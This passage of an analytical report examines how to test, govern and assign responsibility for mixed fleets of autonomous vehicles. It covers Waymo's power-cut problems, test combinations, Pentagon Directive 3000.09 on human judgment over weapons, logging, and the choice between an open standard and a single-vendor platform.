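- An alert warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase.
- Staff can mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often.
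- Hotline staff receive more training, and the company sorts operational problems by priority.
- A line of communication with the city stays open during large events.

Marking the area is probably the most effective of these, because it reduces the number of questions instead of adding people to answer them. But it removes a human check from many cars at once. If someone marks the wrong area, or the cars misjudge junctions where police are directing traffic, the error could affect all of those cars.

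Waymo would not tell the hearing when it would have more capacity to respond. SFCTA also reports that Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, although the company had published figures for its worldwide fleet two weeks earlier.

Most of these changes deal with power cuts, but the next two events had other causes. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge in heavy traffic and blocked streets in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service there in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. A map of dark traffic lights would not have helped with either event. An operator on the coast would do better with an alert for any sudden rise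 in requests and a preset rule for how many vehicles to bring in when it sounds.

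## Who tests the combination and who answers for it

Waymo runs its cars, their driving software and the remote assistance, so San Francisco knew which company to question after the power cut. Responsibility for a mixed fleet is split among more parties. On the coast, one company might supply the shared layer, three others might supply the vehicles, and a fifth, the integrator, might write the adapters and connect everything. The operator and the commander belong to an armed force. All five companies could test their own work thoroughly without anyone testing the whole fleet.

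### What conformance tests leave out

A conformance test checks that a product follows a message standard. For example, a tester sends an adapter an order to hold at 50 metres, then checks that the adapter converts the units correctly, acknowledges the order and rejects impossible values. These tests are easy to repeat and catch many translation errors.

They do not show what two vehicles do near each other. If the coastal fleet loses its link, a quadcopter and the ground vehicle could both return correctly to the same spot, and the quadcopter would land on the ground vehicle.

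A pass also shows only that a product meets what the standard specifies. NATO leaves some behaviour to whoever writes the adapter, and the factory and mining standards leave safe operation to the companies involved. A buyer can learn little from a certificate that doesn't list the optional features and software versions tested.

The people in charge of these standards saw the difficulty early. *Interoperability Breakout Panel*, from the American defence trade association NDIA, summarises a discussion in about 2008 that included the chair of the JAUS committee and the custodian of STANAG 4586. The panel asked whether there was a solid way to measure compliance, and whether unmanned systems needed their own "Underwriters Lab", after the American company that tests electrical goods. It listed safety as a separate issue, with open questions about handovers, emergency stops and whether a controller's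 functions match the vehicle's. Such a laboratory could certify single products, but each buyer's combination would still need its own tests.

### 48 combinations, or 504

Suppose a force owns 8 types of vehicle, each with 3 software versions in service, and the layer has 2 versions. Testing every vehicle version with every layer version, one vehicle at a time, takes 8 × 3 × 2 = 48 tests.

Eight types make 28 pairs of different types. Each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of vehicle software, and each of these can run under either version of the layer:

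28 × 9 × 2 = 504

At two tests per working day, testing the pairs would take about a year. Groups of three different types have 3,024 combinations, and a fleet with one vehicle of each type has 13,122. These figures leave out weather, settings and pairs of vehicles of the same type running different versions.

Allowing fewer versions is the simplest way to shrink the list. With one approved version of each vehicle's software and one of the layer, only 8 single tests and 28 pairs remain. But the force then has to update every vehicle of a type at the same time, which is hard when some are at sea.

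Several types can also share a test. An exercise with all eight covers 28 pairs at once, and a careful choice of versions can cover all 504 combinations in 30 exercises. But the organisers have to make sure each pair meets, and when something goes wrong they must work out which vehicles caused it.

Simulation that runs the vehicles' real software is faster than trials with real vehicles. At ten minutes per pair, one computer would finish all 504 pairs in 84 hours. Simulation could find a wrong height reference or two return routes that cross, but it would be much less reliable for problems involving waves, radio interference or anything its programmers had not thought of. Its best use is to pick out the combinations that most need a real trial.

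Those trials can start with little risk. A boat first receives commands on a trailer with its propeller removed, then alone in closed water, then near a second boat, and finally in a full fleet while testers cut the links. Each stage should include awkward situations such as towing, when the June 2025 accident happened.

Regression tests repeat a fixed set of checks after each change to find anything that has stopped working. A fourth version of one vehicle's software adds 2 single combinations and 42 pairs to test, while a third version of the layer adds 24 single combinations and 252 pairs. A layer update therefore needs about six times as much testing as a vehicle update.

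Monitoring the fleet in use can catch some faults the tests missed. Software can compare each order with what the vehicle did, and flag a boat that moves 30 metres during a "hold". Somebody also needs the authority to take the boats out of service because of that warning, before anyone gets hurt.

### Directive 3000.09 in late 2026

For armed vehicles, the main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the January 2023 text remains the best guide.

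The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover the coastal search fleet, even though the fleet's boats could kill a swimmer. If the force armed one boat, the directive would cover that boat. It is less clear how the directive would treat an unarmed quadcopter that finds the boat's targets, or the software layer that connects the two. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) warns that autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected platforms, which would strain a policy written for individual weapons.

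The directive requires realistic trials of weapons against opponents who adapt. These must include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which could cover vehicles that are safe separately but dangerous together. After the first operational tests, every change needs further testing to confirm that it has not weakened critical safety features, and some changes may require new trials of the whole system. The organisation that owns the weapon must also monitor whether changes in the weapon's design or surroundings call for more tests. The directive does not set a minimum number of combinations to test.

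The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Horowitz (2025), a former Pentagon official, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it does not require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for not clearing up such ambiguities. Some flexibility makes sense because a system that shoots down missiles may have only seconds to act, but it also makes the requirement hard to fail.

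Other requirements are easier to check. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Its controls must show which actions are the operator's and which are the system's, report the system's status and give a clear way to switch functions off. A display that reports "all vehicles stopping" while one armed boat is out of contact would probably not meet these requirements.

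Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. The exceptions include weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised weapons that defend drones or drone boats by attacking equipment rather than people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it would not discuss reviews of any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot easily check how the process works.

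A shared layer could change a weapon's category without anyone touching the weapon. Just Security notes that some weapons can attack by themselves but military policy makes them wait for an operator's consent. If a setting in the layer enforces that requirement, changing the setting could remove the requirement from every connected weapon. The force should treat such a change as a modification of the weapons, which would normally require the senior review.

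Congress may add to these rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require designs that let people exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome the Senate's interest but see important gaps in the protection of civilians.

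### When one order sets many vehicles moving

Under the directive, an operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla, and leave the weapons to attack its members. A type of vessel does not count as a group, so an order to "stop any fast boats" leaves the choice of targets to the software.

A group of targets may also scatter after a commander approves an attack. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm sent to attack a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, which arrives to find that the tanks have dispersed. It is uncertain whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, or whether the commander who approved the original attack would answer for an unlawful strike. Boats would be harder still, because after 20 minutes at 30 knots in different directions, they could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,080 square kilometres, among any fishing boats there.

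The best argument that fleet-level orders keep a person in command is that commanders have always worked this way. A captain who tells a platoon to hold a bridge sets the purpose, the place and the limits without choosing where each soldier stands. The captain can roughly predict what will follow and can call it off. A commander can set more exact limits for a fleet than for soldiers, and every vehicle can check them. Giving the fleet one order also leaves the commander more time to consider whether to act at all. Someone approving 20 separate movements may be too busy to notice that the whole attack is a mistake.

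But the soldiers in the platoon also use their judgment. One of them may see a child on the bridge and hold fire. If software replaces the platoon, the commander's one decision has to replace thirty people's, and the commander makes it before anyone has seen the bridge. The software also draws the map and writes the plan. The commander can approve the plan with one click but needs time and a reason to refuse it, and the software may change the plan after approval.

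Speed makes this worse. The OFFSET commander who deployed 74 vehicles in 35 minutes had an average of 28 seconds for each. Critics told a Washington hearing in September 2026 that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Political promises so far set a low standard, since a person who approves a plan without reading it is still involved.

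The first argument is stronger for searching and moving, because an operator can usually correct a poor route, whereas nobody can undo a strike. An order to attack preserves the commander's judgment only if it defines its targets narrowly, expires soon and requires new approval when the group scatters or the software changes the plan.

A force can test whether approval has become a formality by mixing plans that contain a serious mistake, such as a hospital inside the target area, with ordinary ones. If operators approve most of the flawed plans, the approval step offers little protection.

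Australia's coalition partners have three different policy formulas on human judgment, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. An armed drone handed from one ally's control station to another's could therefore need a different kind of approval for the same order.

### One drifting boat and five parties

Responsibility is no easier to assign when the vehicles are unarmed. Suppose the maker of the drone boats issues an update that makes "hold" switch off the motors, and mentions the change in the release notes. The adapter still sends "hold", and the layer's display turns green as soon as a boat accepts the command. The operator orders a hold, sees green and turns to a quadcopter with a low battery. In four minutes, a one-knot current carries the boat about 120 metres, and the boat pins a swimmer against the rocks.

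| Party | Possible failing | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer vendor | The display showed "holding" when the boat had only accepted the order | What the screen showed, beside the boat's reported positions |
| Boat maker | It changed what a command does without a clear warning | Release notes, and when each customer received them |
| Integrator | It connected the updated boats without repeating its tests | The tested versions and the versions running that day |
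| Operator | They missed the drift | Alarms, and what else needed attention in those four minutes |
| Commander | They gave one person five vehicles, or let the fleet go out with an untested update | The roster, the briefing and the decision to launch |

The operator is the easiest to blame but probably the least at fault, because the screen was falsely reassuring. The operator would be more at fault if an alarm had sounded for three minutes. The integrator was best placed to prevent the accident, because testing "hold" once after the update would have revealed the change. But if the integrator's contract ended on delivery, the force had become its own integrator, perhaps without realising it, and whoever accepted the update should answer for the accident.

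For armed vehicles, Directive 3000.09 requires the services to design and test weapons and train people properly, and requires combatant commanders to use weapons in line with their testing and approval. It defines "failure" broadly enough to include human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, so blaming the operator doesn't excuse the designers. A company's duties have to come from its contract, which should set how much notice a maker gives before an update, who pays for the new tests, who keeps the records and who can ground the fleet.

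### Logs that can tell them apart

To settle the case of the drifting boat, investigators would have to trace one order from the operator's screen to the motors. Each order needs an identification number that stays the same through every translation. The log should record what the operator entered, how the layer interpreted it, what the adapter sent, the boat's response and what its motors did. It should also record the software versions and settings, the quality of the radio link, and who had control.

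The software layer's clock has to agree with the clocks on the vehicles. If the layer records a stop order at 14:03:10 and the boat records a motor start at 14:03:11, no one can tell which came first if their clocks might be two seconds apart.

Telemetry logs are probably easy to store. At about 32 kilobits a second each, the rate in the NC2S security tests, five vehicles produce less than 600 megabytes in eight hours, though video would need far more. Ownership of the logs is a harder problem, because a layer vendor with the only copy would control the evidence about its own product. The vehicles should keep separate records, and the force should receive both sets automatically. The directive requires that the relevant staff can audit the technology and data sources, but it doesn't list what to record. Without public records of this kind, outsiders still can't tell what caused the July 2025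 collision between two drone boats.

### An open standard or one company's platform

The two main ways to organise a shared layer divide this work differently. With a government-owned open standard, any company can build a layer or an adapter. With a platform, one company supplies the layer and decides how others connect to it.

A platform run by one company has safety advantages over an open standard. The company can test each vehicle with its layer before releasing an update, and it learns of faults from every customer. After an accident, the force knows whom to call first. With an open standard, the layer vendor and the adapter's author can each produce a certificate and blame the other, and perhaps neither has the money or the duty to test the layer and adapter together.

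One fault in the platform can reach every fleet that uses it. A force that has built its training and adapters around the platform may also have no practical way to stop using it, even after it loses confidence in the software. Companies that build to an open standard write their own code, so a bug in one layer is less likely to appear in the others. They can still make the same mistake if the standard is ambiguous and they all misread it the same way.

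The White House memorandum blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". It orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially change, without the government's knowledge and approval, an AI system that troops rely on. This requirement would help testers, because an unannounced update could invalidate months of work. It might also delay a vendor that has found a dangerous fault and wants to switch the software off at once, so the contract should allow for emergencies.

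There are no published accident rates comparing the two arrangements. On reasoning alone, a mixture is probably best, with the government owning the interface and the tests of each combination, and one named integrator answering for each fleet. The software layer could still be a company's platform, as long as another platform could replace it. This mixture costs more than buying a finished platform, and the government would need enough engineers to run the tests.

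### Where the US services stood

In 2026 the American services were using both approaches. The Air Force Research Laboratory supported UCI, an open standard, while the Army built Anduril's and Palantir's software into its common data layer. Several services were also separately looking for common controllers.

The Pentagon was trying to bring these efforts together. In July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, and each service will set up a component of it, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

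The Autonomous Warfare Command is still mostly a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability. The Pentagon plans to confer with Congress about the command's powers to buy equipment by the end of 2026 and to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing. The White House did order standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, but officials may decide not to publish them.

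The new command could become the obvious body to test the combined systems, or it could become one more party responsible for only a part. Directive 3000.09 makes the "owning Component" responsible for monitoring a weapon after it enters service. If the Navy owns the boats, the Marine Corps owns the quadcopters and the new command supplies the software layer, each can monitor its own part properly without anyone monitoring the fleet as a whole.
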